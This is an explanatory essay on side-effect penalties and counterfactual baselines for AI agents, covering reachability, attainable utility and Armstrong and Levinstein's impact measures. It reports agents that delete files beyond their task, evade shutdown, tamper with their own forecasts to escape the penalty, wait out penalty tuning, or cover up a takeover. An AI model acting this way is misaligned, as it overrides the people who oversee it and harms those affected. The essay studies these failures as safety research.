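# Counterfactual baselines for side-effect penalties in AI agents

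## Why a side-effect penalty needs a baseline

A side-effect penalty reduces an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world more than its task requires. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties because the goal a designer writes down leaves out most of what the designer cares about. To apply one, the designer needs a baseline, which is a state of the world, or a sequence of states, to compare with the agent's world. If the baseline is poorly chosen, the penalty can encourage behaviour that nobody wants.

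The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, since the detour takes longer and the reward doesn't account for the vase. The broken vase is a side effect, a change the agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares this case with that of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. The designer wants an agent that avoids the vase but breaks the eggs. A flat rule against irreversible changes would forbid breaking either, however large the reward for the omelette, because neither a vase nor an egg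 can be put back together.

### Why not list the forbidden effects?

Taking reward away for breaking the vase deals with only one side effect. The robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, as Amodei and colleagues point out, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds scratched furniture and collisions with people. The list grows as the agent becomes more capable. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) imagine a powerful AI with the goal of curing one person's cancer, which it could achieve by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. So the designer adds a clause against killing, then one against imprisoning people, then one against reducing their happiness or free will, with no obvious place to stop.

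*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) connects this to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. In practice, designers patch the reward after each unexpected side effect, which is tedious and doesn't prevent new ones.

Lists work where someone can write the rules down and check them. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as reading a thing before changing it and not repeating a request that was just refused. Agents rewarded only for the outcome learned the tasks but broke the rules. Adding a separate penalty for each violation brought violations close to zero while task success stayed high. This is a good reason to use a list instead of a general theory of side effects when the job is narrow and its hazards are known.

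Even a computer's file system contains much that an agent can damage outside its task. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 incidents and exploits in which AI agents overwrote, deleted or leaked files. Some agents wiped whole drives or erased home directories, and 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Where the reports showed whether the victims could recover, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly permanent.

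The case for a general penalty rests on two observations by Amodei and colleagues. First, side effects are similar across tasks. Knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot came to paint or to clean. Second, people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to make things worse than better. Both observations have exceptions, but together they suggest penalising all change and relying on the task reward to outweigh the penalty for changes the task needs.

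### The penalised reward

The proposals use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent chooses an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent learns to choose actions that bring the largest total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. One action is the no-op, which means doing nothing for one time step. Krakovna and colleagues assume in their 2018 paper that a no-op has the same effect as turning the agent off for that step.

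With a side-effect penalty, the agent receives at each step

**r − β · d(s; b)**

Here r is the task reward, s is the current state and b is the baseline state. The deviation measure d turns the difference between s and b into a number, and the scaling factor β sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of deviation. Armstrong and Levinstein use a formula of the same shape. They add that the designer should cap the task reward, because otherwise the agent could accept an enormous penalty in exchange for an even larger reward.

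The formula penalizes the agent for breaking both the eggs and the vase, without distinguishing intended effects from unintended ones. At a suitable β, the penalty for the vase exceeds the small gain from a shorter walk, while the penalty for the eggs stays below the large reward for an omelette. The agent still breaks the vase if β is too low, and stands still if β is too high. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) loosely interpret the scaling factor as the designer's belief about how far the task reward might be wrong.

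*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found the same trade-off in an experiment with a narrower penalty. It studied language-model agents that do favours for one another, including favours that damage an absent team's work. Penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the added safety came from helping less.

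A designer can combine any baseline (what the agent's world is compared with) with any deviation measure (how the difference becomes a number). Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add a third ingredient, a model good enough to predict what the agent's actions will do. Keeping the baseline and the measure separate helps with diagnosis, because when an agent with a penalty misbehaves in a test, the fault could be in either. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post summarising the early experiments, traces different failures to each.

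### Three deviation measures in a world of four states

Two of the common measures use reachability, which is how easily an agent can get from one state to another. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is γ raised to the number of steps the best route takes, averaged over random outcomes, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. A state is fully reachable from itself, so R(x; x) = 1, and R(x; y) = 0 if no route exists. When γ = 1, reachability depends only on whether the agent can get to y, regardless of the number of steps.

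**Unreachability** is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

UR(s; b) = 1 − R(s; b)

**Relative reachability** is the average loss of access to all the states x in the world, of which there are N:

RR(s; b) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

**Attainable utility** replaces states with a set of M auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other things someone might want from the agent. If V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s under one of these functions, then

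AU(s; b) = (1/M) · Σ |V(b) − V(s)|

with the sum running over all the functions.

Take a room with two vases and a robot at the near wall. *Start* is that state. In *Safe* the robot has crossed the room with both vases whole, in *One*, it has crossed and broken one vase, and in *Two* it has crossed and broken both. Count each route across as a single move. From *Safe* the robot can go back to *Start* in one move or knock over one or both vases in one move; from *One* it can only stay or go on to *Two*; from *Two* it can go nowhere, since nobody can mend a vase. With γ = 0.9 the reachabilities are:

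| From | to *Start* | to *Safe* | to *One* | to *Two* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Start* | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *Safe* | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *One* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| *Two* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let *Start* be the baseline. For attainable utility, use four auxiliary reward functions, one per state, each paying 1 the first time the agent is in that state and nothing afterwards. The values V are then the same numbers as in the table. For *One*, relative reachability adds a loss of 1 (no way back to *Start*) to a loss of 0.9 (no way to *Safe*) and divides by four, which gives 0.475. Attainable utility also counts the robot's improved access to *One* itself, a change of 0.1, and comes to 0.5. The full results are:

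| State reached | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe* | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| *One* | 1 | 0.475 | 0.5 |
| *Two* | 1 | 0.7 | 0.725 |

Unreachability is already at its maximum after one vase is broken, so breaking the second adds no penalty. Suppose the robot earns 10 for taking the straight line through both vases, 9.5 for a path that breaks one and 9 for going round both, and the episode ends when it arrives. Under unreachability it goes round, as it should, once β exceeds about 1.1. But suppose the detour takes so long that it earns nothing, so that the task now requires breaking something, as the omelette does. Breaking one vase then scores 9.5 − β and breaking both scores 10 − β, so the robot breaks both at every β up to 10 and stays at the wall above 10. No value of β makes it break just one, whereas under relative reachability it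 breaks just one for any β between about 2.2 and 20.

This also shows why tuning β by trial can go wrong. A common procedure starts with a high value and lowers it until the agent does something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that a single step may go from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it acts unsafely. With unreachability in the two-vase room, no value in between makes the agent act both usefully and safely.

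Under unreachability, a robot that breaks one vase out of a hundred gets a penalty of 1, and so does a robot that breaks them all. Krakovna and colleagues make the same objection in their 2020 paper, using an egg and a kitchen fire. Relative reachability gives the two robots different penalties, but the size of the difference depends on how states are defined. If a state records only how many vases are broken, there are 101 states. With γ = 1, breaking one vase makes one state unreachable, for a penalty of 1/101, while breaking all hundred gives a penalty of 100/101. If a state records *which* vases are broken, there are 2 to the power of 100 states, and the first breakage makes half of them unreachable. The penalty is then 0.5 for one vase and just under 1 for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value access to them, perhaps with weights learned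 from human feedback. This would bring back some of the human input that the general penalty was meant to avoid.

Attainable utility similarly depends on its reward functions. If the only function gave one unit of reward for each vase that can still hold flowers, the penalty for breaking two vases would be exactly twice the penalty for breaking one. Turner and colleagues chose their reward functions at random, and found that preserving the ability to pursue even random goals tended to preserve the ability to pursue the right one.

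Attainable utility also differs from relative reachability in penalizing gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues penalize gains with shutdown in mind. If people are about to switch the agent off, it can evade them and keep abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalize this. The drawback is that attainable utility also penalizes the agent for opening up useful new options, even ones that make it better able to do what people want.

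None of the three measures, as defined here, specifies which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It may pick the reaction that makes the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and a larger quantity of a harmless gas would have been far better. Victoria Krakovna, interviewed on the podcast AXRP, doubted that a measure with no information about human preferences could be useful, though she thought a separate low-impact term might make an agent's reward easier to interpret.

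### The starting state, and the diner who wants to eat

The two-vase room used a starting-state baseline, which is the state of the world when the agent began. This baseline is simple and doesn't require guessing what would have happened without the agent. It also makes sense if people had arranged the room to their liking before the agent arrived, because the starting state is then the one to protect.

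Comparing the result with the starting state works well enough when only the agent changes the environment. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents by comparing the files left after a run with the project's original code repository. In 24% of file-management cases, the agent smolagents, running GPT-5, deleted files that nobody had asked it to delete. The researchers still had to filter out cache files that appear whenever code runs, and to inspect some altered files by hand to judge whether the agent had meant to change them.

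Outside a sandbox, the world changes by itself. Turner and colleagues mention the hands of a clock, which deviate from their starting position as time passes. An agent penalized for every deviation from the starting state, including those it didn't cause, has a reason to stop the clock.

A diner will eat a plate of food at the next time step unless the robot takes it away. There are three states, *Served*, *Eaten* and *Taken*, and the robot can put a taken plate back. The robot's penalty uses relative reachability with γ = 1 and the starting state, *Served*, as the baseline. All three states are reachable from *Served*, but only *Eaten* is reachable from *Eaten*, so the robot receives a penalty of 2β/3 if it does nothing. If it takes the plate, it receives no penalty, because it can still reach every state by returning the plate and letting the diner eat. The penalty therefore gives the robot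 an incentive to take the diner's food, and a larger β strengthens that incentive.

This is called interference, which means stopping changes that the agent did not cause in order to keep the world near the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues also saw it in simulation when they tested agents beside a sushi conveyor belt. Agents penalized for unreachability did not interfere there, because nothing they did could bring the starting state back. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that this exception was an artefact of the toy environment. In the lunch example, the robot can return the plate, so penalizing unreachability leads to interference as well.

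The 2020 paper gives a precise test for whether an agent has an incentive to interfere. The test sets the task reward to zero, so that only the side-effect term remains. The agent has the incentive if some course of action now scores better than the default, such as doing nothing. The paper's smallest example has two states. By default the world moves from the first to the second and cannot return, but the agent can keep it in the first. The agent receives a bonus, calculated without a baseline, for being able to carry out possible future tasks, each of which is to reach one of the two states. Keeping the world in the first state leaves both tasks possible. This scores better than the default whenever the probability of the first task exceeds (1 − γ) times the probability of the second. At γ = 0.99, the agent lets the world change only if the second task is at least a hundred times as likely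 as the first.

The solution is to compare the current state with the state the world would have reached by now without the agent. In the lunch example, the baseline becomes *Eaten*. Letting the diner eat then causes no deviation, so the robot can't reduce its penalty by taking the plate. Under relative reachability, the robot is indifferent between taking the plate and letting the diner eat, because *Taken* loses no options compared with *Eaten*. Under attainable utility, with one reward function per state as before, the penalty for taking the plate is 2β/3.

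In the view of Krakovna and colleagues, any bad outcomes in the default course of the world are not side effects of the agent, and a baseline of this sort is meant to filter them out. Using it does not mean recommending the default course. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise distinguishes a baseline for measuring impact from a reference value for judging how well an agent performs.

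A baseline can exclude the agent's influence in several ways. Armstrong and Levinstein use the never-switched-on baseline, which is the probable course of the world given that the AI was never switched on. The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the task began. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

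These counterfactual baselines also cause problems. One is offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own effects, including wanted ones, to return the world to the baseline. For example, a robot that has been rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal may then throw the vase away, because that is what would have happened without the robot. Another problem is delayed effects, which appear some steps after the action that caused them. If an agent drops a vase from a high building and the baseline restarts from the current state at every step, the falling vase will break even if the agent does nothing more, so the penalty does not count the breakage.

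## Comparing the world with one where the AI was never switched on

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the never-switched-on baseline in 2012. He started from the case of an AI powerful enough to remake the world. Anyone forecasting that world's future should first find out the AI's goal, because an AI that maximises paperclips will fill the planet with them regardless of who wins the next election. If an AI has little impact, learning whether it is on should hardly change the forecast. Armstrong wanted to measure that change and subtract it from the AI's reward. Armstrong and Levinstein developed the idea in a paper dated 2015, which offers four ways to compute the measure.

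Like the other counterfactual baselines, this one removes the incentive to take the diner's lunch. It also handles delayed effects, because the comparison can cover everything that happens after the AI is switched on. If the AI drops a vase from a high building, the damage counts against it no matter when the vase lands. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent can avoid a limit on its own abilities, such as the one attainable utility imposes, by building a second AI without that limit. A measure based on the state of the world includes the second AI's effects as well.

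Armstrong also thought the proposal would be easier for designers than teaching an AI human values. In the comments on a later post, *Reduced impact AI no back channels*, Armstrong argued that teaching values requires solving moral problems, while reduced impact requires only an AI that understands physics and position. A commenter added that greater intelligence makes a reduced-impact AI better at keeping its impact low, but makes a confined AI better at escaping.

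### The capped goal and the noisy wire

Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI the utility function

**U = u − μR**

Here u measures success at the task, R measures impact, and μ weights the impact penalty, as β did in the last section. The proposal requires an upper limit on u because, without one, there may be no value of μ that leads the AI to choose a modest plan. For example, a modest plan might make a thousand paperclips with an R of 0.02, while a drastic plan turns much of the planet into 10²⁰ paperclips with an R of 0.8. If u is simply the number of paperclips, the AI prefers the modest plan to the drastic one only when μ exceeds about 1.3 × 10²⁰. It prefers the modest plan to doing nothing only when μ is below 50,000, so no value of μ satisfies both conditions.

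If u instead rises to 1 at a thousand paperclips and stays there, the modest plan earns perhaps 0.99, because something might go wrong. The drastic plan still earns slightly more, because it makes reaching a thousand more certain. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, compares this with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose broomsticks multiply and keep filling a cauldron, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full. But the extra certainty adds only 0.01, and the AI chooses the modest plan at any μ between about 0.013 and 49.5.

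The cap must be low enough for an unambitious plan to come close to it. If the modest plan earned only 0.02, it would beat doing nothing only for μ below 1 and beat the drastic plan only for μ above about 1.26, so again no setting would work. In general, a suitable μ exists only if the modest plan has a higher ratio of u to R than the drastic plan. Armstrong and Levinstein's main version of R is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1, although they write that R has no upper bound. The penalty therefore cannot exceed μ, which makes the cap on u even more necessary.

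R compares a forecast of the world if the AI is on with a forecast if it is off. The probability of an outcome A given that the AI is off is the probability that A happens and the AI is off, divided by the probability that the AI is off. If the AI is certain to come on, both of these probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore propose sending the activation signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write X for the event that the signal gets through and ¬X for the event that the gas blocks it.

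The designer can make the chance that the gas blocks the signal as small as they like, so the AI almost always starts and the baseline is still well defined. Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a million, and A follows in 40% of those cases. Then P(A | ¬X) is 0.4, the same as if the gas blocked half of all signals and A still followed in 40% of those cases. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, but note that a causal comparison might be preferable.

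People's reactions can spoil the comparison. If the AI fails to start, its owners will probably try again, and the world given ¬X will then contain a working AI too. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting other techniques so that the AI ignores later attempts, but don't give details. News that the AI is running could also change the world before the AI has done anything. They propose keeping the AI in a sealed room to hide whether it is on, so that any visible difference comes from its decisions. In *Reduced impact AI no back channels*, the AI has an hour in the room, after which its operators overwrite its mind and shake the room vigorously.

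### Sorting worlds into cells

A complete description of a world includes whether the signal got through, so no completely described world is possible both given X and given ¬X. The obvious ways of comparing the two forecasts therefore fail. For example, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is 1, its maximum, whatever the AI does.

Arbital describes the general danger that a penalty stops affecting which action the AI picks once every action receives the maximum penalty. This failure might appear only after training. An AI with a crude picture of the world may believe that most of its actions affect few things. When it learns that every action slightly moves every particle, a penalty on the number of things affected becomes the same for every plan.

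Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, fails in a different way. For distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log(P(w) / Q(w))

with the sum running over all worlds w. If some outcome is possible under P and impossible under Q, the division by zero makes the total infinite. Let P be the forecast with the AI off and Q the forecast with it on. The blocked signal has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q, so the divergence is infinite for every plan, including the plan of doing nothing.

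Armstrong and Levinstein's solution is coarse-graining, which means treating worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen list of variables. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They would want millions or billions of such variables. The vector V_w lists the values of all of them in world w, and two worlds v and w are equivalent when their vectors match:

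v ≅ w if and only if V_v = V_w

Continuous quantities such as pressure have to go into bins, because otherwise hardly any two worlds would agree. A set of equivalent worlds forms a cell. The list leaves out the state of the wire, so the same cell can contain worlds with the AI on and worlds with it off. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

**R = max |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|**

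Two variables with two bins each make four cells:

| Cell | AI off | AI on, modest plan | AI on, drastic plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure normal, market up | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Pressure normal, market down | 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pressure low, market up | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Pressure low, market down | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| **R** | | **0.02** | **0.8** |

The largest change to any cell is 0.02 under the modest plan, in the first cell, and 0.8 under the drastic plan, in the last. Grouping the worlds into cells also makes Kullback–Leibler divergence usable. It is about 0.001 for the modest plan and 1.9 for the drastic one.

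Two worlds fall into different cells if they differ in even one variable. An AI therefore can't offset one large change by leaving everything else alone, as it could if the measure averaged over the variables.

The list should leave out variables that would reveal whether the AI is on, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. The whole county's consumption can be included if the AI's share is lost in the noise. The remaining variables don't need careful definitions. For example, the closing numbers of the stock exchange in Shanghai can be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire carries noise or nothing, and that world still goes into a cell. This is much easier than defining happiness or free will.

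The AI estimates R from its own forecasts, so nobody has to measure the variables either. If it can't foresee how it will affect a variable, the two probabilities stay close, so the penalty falls mainly on effects the AI could have planned. Armstrong and Levinstein want this result for accidents such as a close election decided by the breakfast the AI made for one voter.

The drawback is that R depends on the AI's forecasting system. If the AI alters that system so that it predicts no change, the penalty disappears without any reduction in the impact. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the reply that an AI committed to low impact would preserve that commitment in its future versions, but they don't find it fully reassuring. Naiff and Goel think an AI has more to gain from falsifying its forecasts than from tampering with an ordinary reward signal, because a false forecast also frees it to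 pursue its goals in the real world.

Taking the largest difference has another weakness, which doesn't show up with only four cells. A cell's probability can't change by more than the larger of its two values, so R can't exceed the highest cell probability in either forecast. In the table, that limit is 0.9 for the drastic plan. With billions of variables, there are more cells than particles in the reachable universe, and even the most likely cell may have a probability close to zero. R would then be close to zero even for a drastic plan.

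Suppose a million cells are equally likely with the AI off, and an AI takeover would make a million other cells equally likely instead. The two forecasts have no cell in common, yet R is only one in a million. Now suppose a harmless plan changes nothing except that it leads to one particular cell once in a hundred thousand times. Its R is about one in a hundred thousand, ten times that of the takeover. Raising μ multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so the takeover is still penalized less. Adding variables can make the problem worse, because it splits the cells into smaller ones.

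Armstrong and Levinstein allow that softer versions of the maximum could work, and Armstrong's 2012 version added up the differences over all the cells, as total variation distance does. Total variation is 1 for the takeover and about 0.00001 for the harmless plan, and it agrees with R in the four-cell table. But it never falls as the cells get finer. With enough variables, almost every world will contain some detail that shows the AI was switched on, and every plan will again score close to 1. A designer who uses total variation needs enough variables to detect a takeover but few enough that a harmless plan still scores low.

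Naiff and Goel restate the measure as the expected size of the largest gap in any one variable. That number doesn't shrink as more variables are added, but it requires a common scale for variables as different as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotation of Io, and the choice of scale determines which matters more.

### Measuring impact without a list of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein's other measures avoid the list. One goes back to the value of knowing that the AI is on. It uses a large set of utility functions, each standing for something that someone might care about, and a large set of other facts about the world:

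R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

E is the expected value, and the maximum runs over every utility function u′ in the set and every selection S of the facts. If the AI has little impact, learning X in addition to the other facts barely changes how well anyone should expect things to go. Attainable utility uses a similar set of functions to measure what the agent could achieve instead of what will probably happen.

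Someone still has to choose the functions. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI, or another superintelligence, could pick a class likely to include whatever people really value, and that the designer could add many more as a safeguard. The functions also need a common scale, because multiplying one by a thousand multiplies its contribution by a thousand. In his 2013 post *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong called an early form of this approach the most promising of the 2012 ideas and tried it on a deliberately unrealistic case, in which nobody observes the AI and an explosion destroys any paperclips it makes.

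Another way to measure an AI's impact is by how easily someone could later detect that it had been switched on. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, they probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal forecaster with unlimited computing power, who examines the world perhaps fifty years later and judges whether the AI was ever on. The real AI only estimates what this forecaster would conclude. Because the forecaster might always find out if given complete data, they instead provide a random sample of the data and gradually enlarge it. The measure, R, is the fraction of the data at which the sample is expected to be more than ten times as probable under one hypothesis (AI on or AI off) as under the other.

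As written, this R is larger when the AI leaves fewer traces, so subtracting μR would penalise the AI for being discreet, which is the opposite of what the penalty should do. Suppose the future world contains a million records, and the forecaster needs about four traces of the AI to reach a verdict. If the AI has left 10,000 traces, a sample of 0.04% of the records is enough, so R is 0.0004. If it has left only 40, the sample has to be 10%, so R is 0.1.

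Using 1 − R as the penalty would fix this. Using 1/R would be riskier, because R can come very close to zero. Arbital describes a proposed penalty with this kind of denominator, which alarmed the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky because the AI would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties.

One reader of *Reduced impact AI no back channels*, which uses a similar measure, suggested that the AI could cheat it by running amok for 49 years and spending the fiftieth putting everything back. Armstrong replied that the AI would have to recreate the missing art and engineering, make new people with false memories, and replace light that had already left the solar system. Inspecting a span of years instead of a single moment would make the cover-up even harder.

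Another reader worried that adding too much noise to the forecaster's data could hide a takeover, while adding too little would leave even the mildest action detectable. Armstrong thought a wide range of noise levels would avoid both problems. An hour's work in a sealed room leaves almost no trace after fifty years, whereas people would have recorded a takeover and broadcast the news.

The most abstract approach compares only the shapes of the two forecasts. Without a powerful AI, probability spreads over many different futures, while an AI that steers the world towards its goal concentrates probability on a few. Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing means, variances and peaks, or finding a divergence that stays finite when the forecasts have no worlds in common. The sum of squared differences between the probabilities is one such divergence. If each forecast spreads evenly over its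 own thousand worlds, the sum is 0.002. If the AI instead makes one world 90% likely, the sum rises above 0.8.

Comparing only the shapes of the two forecasts can miss the most important changes. A plan might give the four cells in the table probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which are the AI-off probabilities in reverse order. The peak and spread would be the same, but if the fourth cell were the one in which everybody is dead, the plan would have quadrupled the chance of extinction. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an AI might produce a forecast that looks ordinary by such tests but is highly optimised for its goal.

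### Values in the choice of variables

Means and variances could catch the reversed forecast, but using them requires a measure of distance between worlds. *Distance Functions are Hard*, an essay on a failed attempt to define how similar two algorithms are, warns that the distance people want probably depends on their values, in which case defining it would be as hard as specifying those values. The same objection applies to the list of variables.

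Naiff and Goel give an example from a 2021 essay by Armstrong. An AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, enough to shift the planets' orbits noticeably over the next billion years. Killing every human would displace far less mass, so an AI that measured its impact by mass would kill everyone if that helped keep the planets on course. People consider this absurd because they care about human lives and not about orbits.

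The problem remains even if worlds are sorted into cells by a list of features. If the list includes the future positions of the planets, and the AI can predict how switching it on shifts them, the forecasts with and without the AI may have no cell in common. The total variation distance between them is then already 1, its maximum, so killing everyone would not increase it. The designer has to take the planets off the list or end the comparison earlier, and either choice requires a judgement about what matters.

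Armstrong and Levinstein expect unintended high-impact plans to become rapidly harder to find as the list of variables grows, even if nobody knows which variable would detect which plan. The number of cells grows exponentially with the length of the list, and the AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once. Armstrong and Levinstein also want to catch the AI early, because an AI that already controlled the world could set the variables to any values it chose.

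Naiff and Goel add some support, arguing that people would count the moon's disappearance as a large impact even if they didn't care about the moon itself, because it would affect so much else. A variable nobody cares about can therefore serve as a proxy for one that matters. People may also agree more readily about whether an event is important than about whether it is good. Where they disagree, the designer can use the highest estimate of its importance, though this makes the AI more cautious.

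A commenter on *Distance Functions are Hard* argued that a measure of similarity need not contain values. The commenter's reason was that AIs with almost any goals could agree on one measure and each lose very little by adopting it, even though they could never agree on a common goal. Another commenter replied that "almost any" assumes a way of weighting goals, and that this weighting is itself a set of values, however abstract.

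A long list closes loopholes better than it answers the objection about values. It makes a drastic plan hard to carry out without disturbing something on the list. But useful work also disturbs things, and someone has to decide which disturbances to excuse. Arbital gives two examples. A cure for cancer lowers hospitals' income and raises the world's population. Pink paint made of nanomachines may keep replicating after the cars are painted and consume bystanders. According to Arbital, it is difficult, though perhaps not impossible, to separate such cases by size of impact alone. As a fallback, Arbital suggests having the AI report a plan's largest effects to its operators, who decide which are acceptable. This requires a measure that reliably finds large effects, but the measure doesn't have to tell good effects from bad.

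### Finding a setting for μ

In the example with the capped paperclip goal, any μ between 0.013 and 49.5 works. A real designer doesn't know where the range starts or ends, or how wide it is. Lowering μ until the AI acts therefore risks jumping straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour, as Lindner and colleagues warn. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine lowering μ a million times with no result, then going too far on the next step.

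Suppose the modest plan earns only 0.03, with R still at 0.02, while the drastic plan earns 1 with R at 0.8. The AI picks the modest plan only when μ is between about 1.24 and 1.5. A designer who starts at 64 and halves μ each time sees the AI do nothing at every setting down to 2, then carry out the drastic plan at 1.

The designer might go too far without noticing. Naiff and Goel point out that the AI may foresee long-term effects that people don't, so a harmful plan can look safe to them. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI no back channels* argued that if the AI expects people to lower μ each time it does nothing, it has a reason to keep doing nothing until μ is low enough to leave it almost unrestrained. Armstrong thought that other design measures could remove this incentive.

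Armstrong and Levinstein are more concerned that a safe range may not exist. Once people can tell that an AI has done something, they will report it and comment on it, and the news might affect AI research, economic policy or even philosophy. An AI that can predict these effects has to count them against any action it takes. It therefore does nothing until μ is low enough to let it act, and then it has a large impact.

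*Reduced impact AI no back channels* exempts the effect that people want from the penalty. In its example, a comet is heading for the Earth, and a laser on the moon could vaporise it if someone supplied the coordinates. Let O be the message that contains them. R compares the world given X and O with the world given ¬X and O, so the penalty doesn't count the message's content. A backup device sends a random message when the AI is off, so that O is still possible. The penalty removes the AI's incentive to influence the world by any other route, but it doesn't make the message safe.

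A commenter pointed out a problem with long messages. A random device would produce a particular one-kilobyte message once in 2⁸¹⁹² attempts. An AI that has to suppose this happened may think it more likely that aliens sent the message as a prank, or that the world is a simulation. It would then limit its impact on a world very different from the real one. The commenter suggested asking for the answer one bit at a time.

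Conditioning on success instead of on the message avoids such extreme coincidences. Suppose the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. Afterwards someone announces whether the chosen stock outperformed all the others. A random pick succeeds one time in a thousand, so a world where the AI is off and the pick succeeds requires some luck but is otherwise ordinary. The AI has to keep the rest of its own world close to that one.

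Armstrong and Levinstein also describe two AIs, Alice and Bob, that aim a laser at an asteroid. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob the other, and each is indifferent to what happens in worlds where the other is on. If Bob is off, the laser misses without Bob's coordinate, so Alice can give the correct value for its own coordinate with almost no impact. The same holds for Bob. Because both are in fact on, the laser receives two correct coordinates and hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can move around and meet, because each would then have to act as if the other were off while seeing that it is on.

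## Comparing the agent with itself doing nothing

Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison needs a forecast of the whole world without the AI. Reinforcement learning researchers replaced that forecast with a simulation. Their agents act in small simulated worlds and can choose a no-op, an action that does nothing, so a program can copy the world, leave the agent idle in the copy, and use the resulting state as the baseline. The initial inaction baseline uses a single copy, made when the task begins and left to run. The stepwise inaction baseline uses a new copy made at every step.

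Let F(s) be the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step, and Fᵗ(s) the state after t idle steps in a row. If the agent starts in state s₀ and has reached state sₜ by time t, the two baselines are:

**Initial inaction: b = Fᵗ(s₀)**

**Stepwise inaction: b = F(sₜ₋₁)**

At step 10, the initial baseline is the outcome of ten idle steps from the start. The stepwise baseline is the outcome of one idle step from the state the agent had produced by step 9. Naiff and Goel add that if the world involves chance, F(s) and the baseline are both random variables.

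The initial inaction baseline differs slightly from the never-switched-on baseline because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent can influence its surroundings just by being present. An idle robot in a corridor, for example, makes people walk around it.

Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. A designer who uses the starting-state baseline assumes that the world already suits them. One who uses initial inaction assumes that processes already under way will make it suit them, and one who uses stepwise inaction assumes that those processes will continue and respond to what the agent does. Suppose someone moves a table to make room for a robot. The stepwise baseline includes the table in its new place from the next step on, but in the initial-inaction baseline the table stays where it was, so the robot keeps being penalized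 for a change that a person made on purpose.

### Filtering out what the agent did not cause

In *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) chose the initial inaction baseline to penalize the agent for its own effects and not for other events, such as a diner eating lunch.

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues turned this into a proof about their bonus for being able to carry out future tasks, which without a baseline rewards interference. With a baseline, the program imagines two agents setting out for the goal of one such task, one from the agent's current state and one from the baseline state. If the best routes take n and n′ steps, the bonus for that task is

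**γ^max(n, n′)**

because the imaginary agent that arrives first has to wait for the other.

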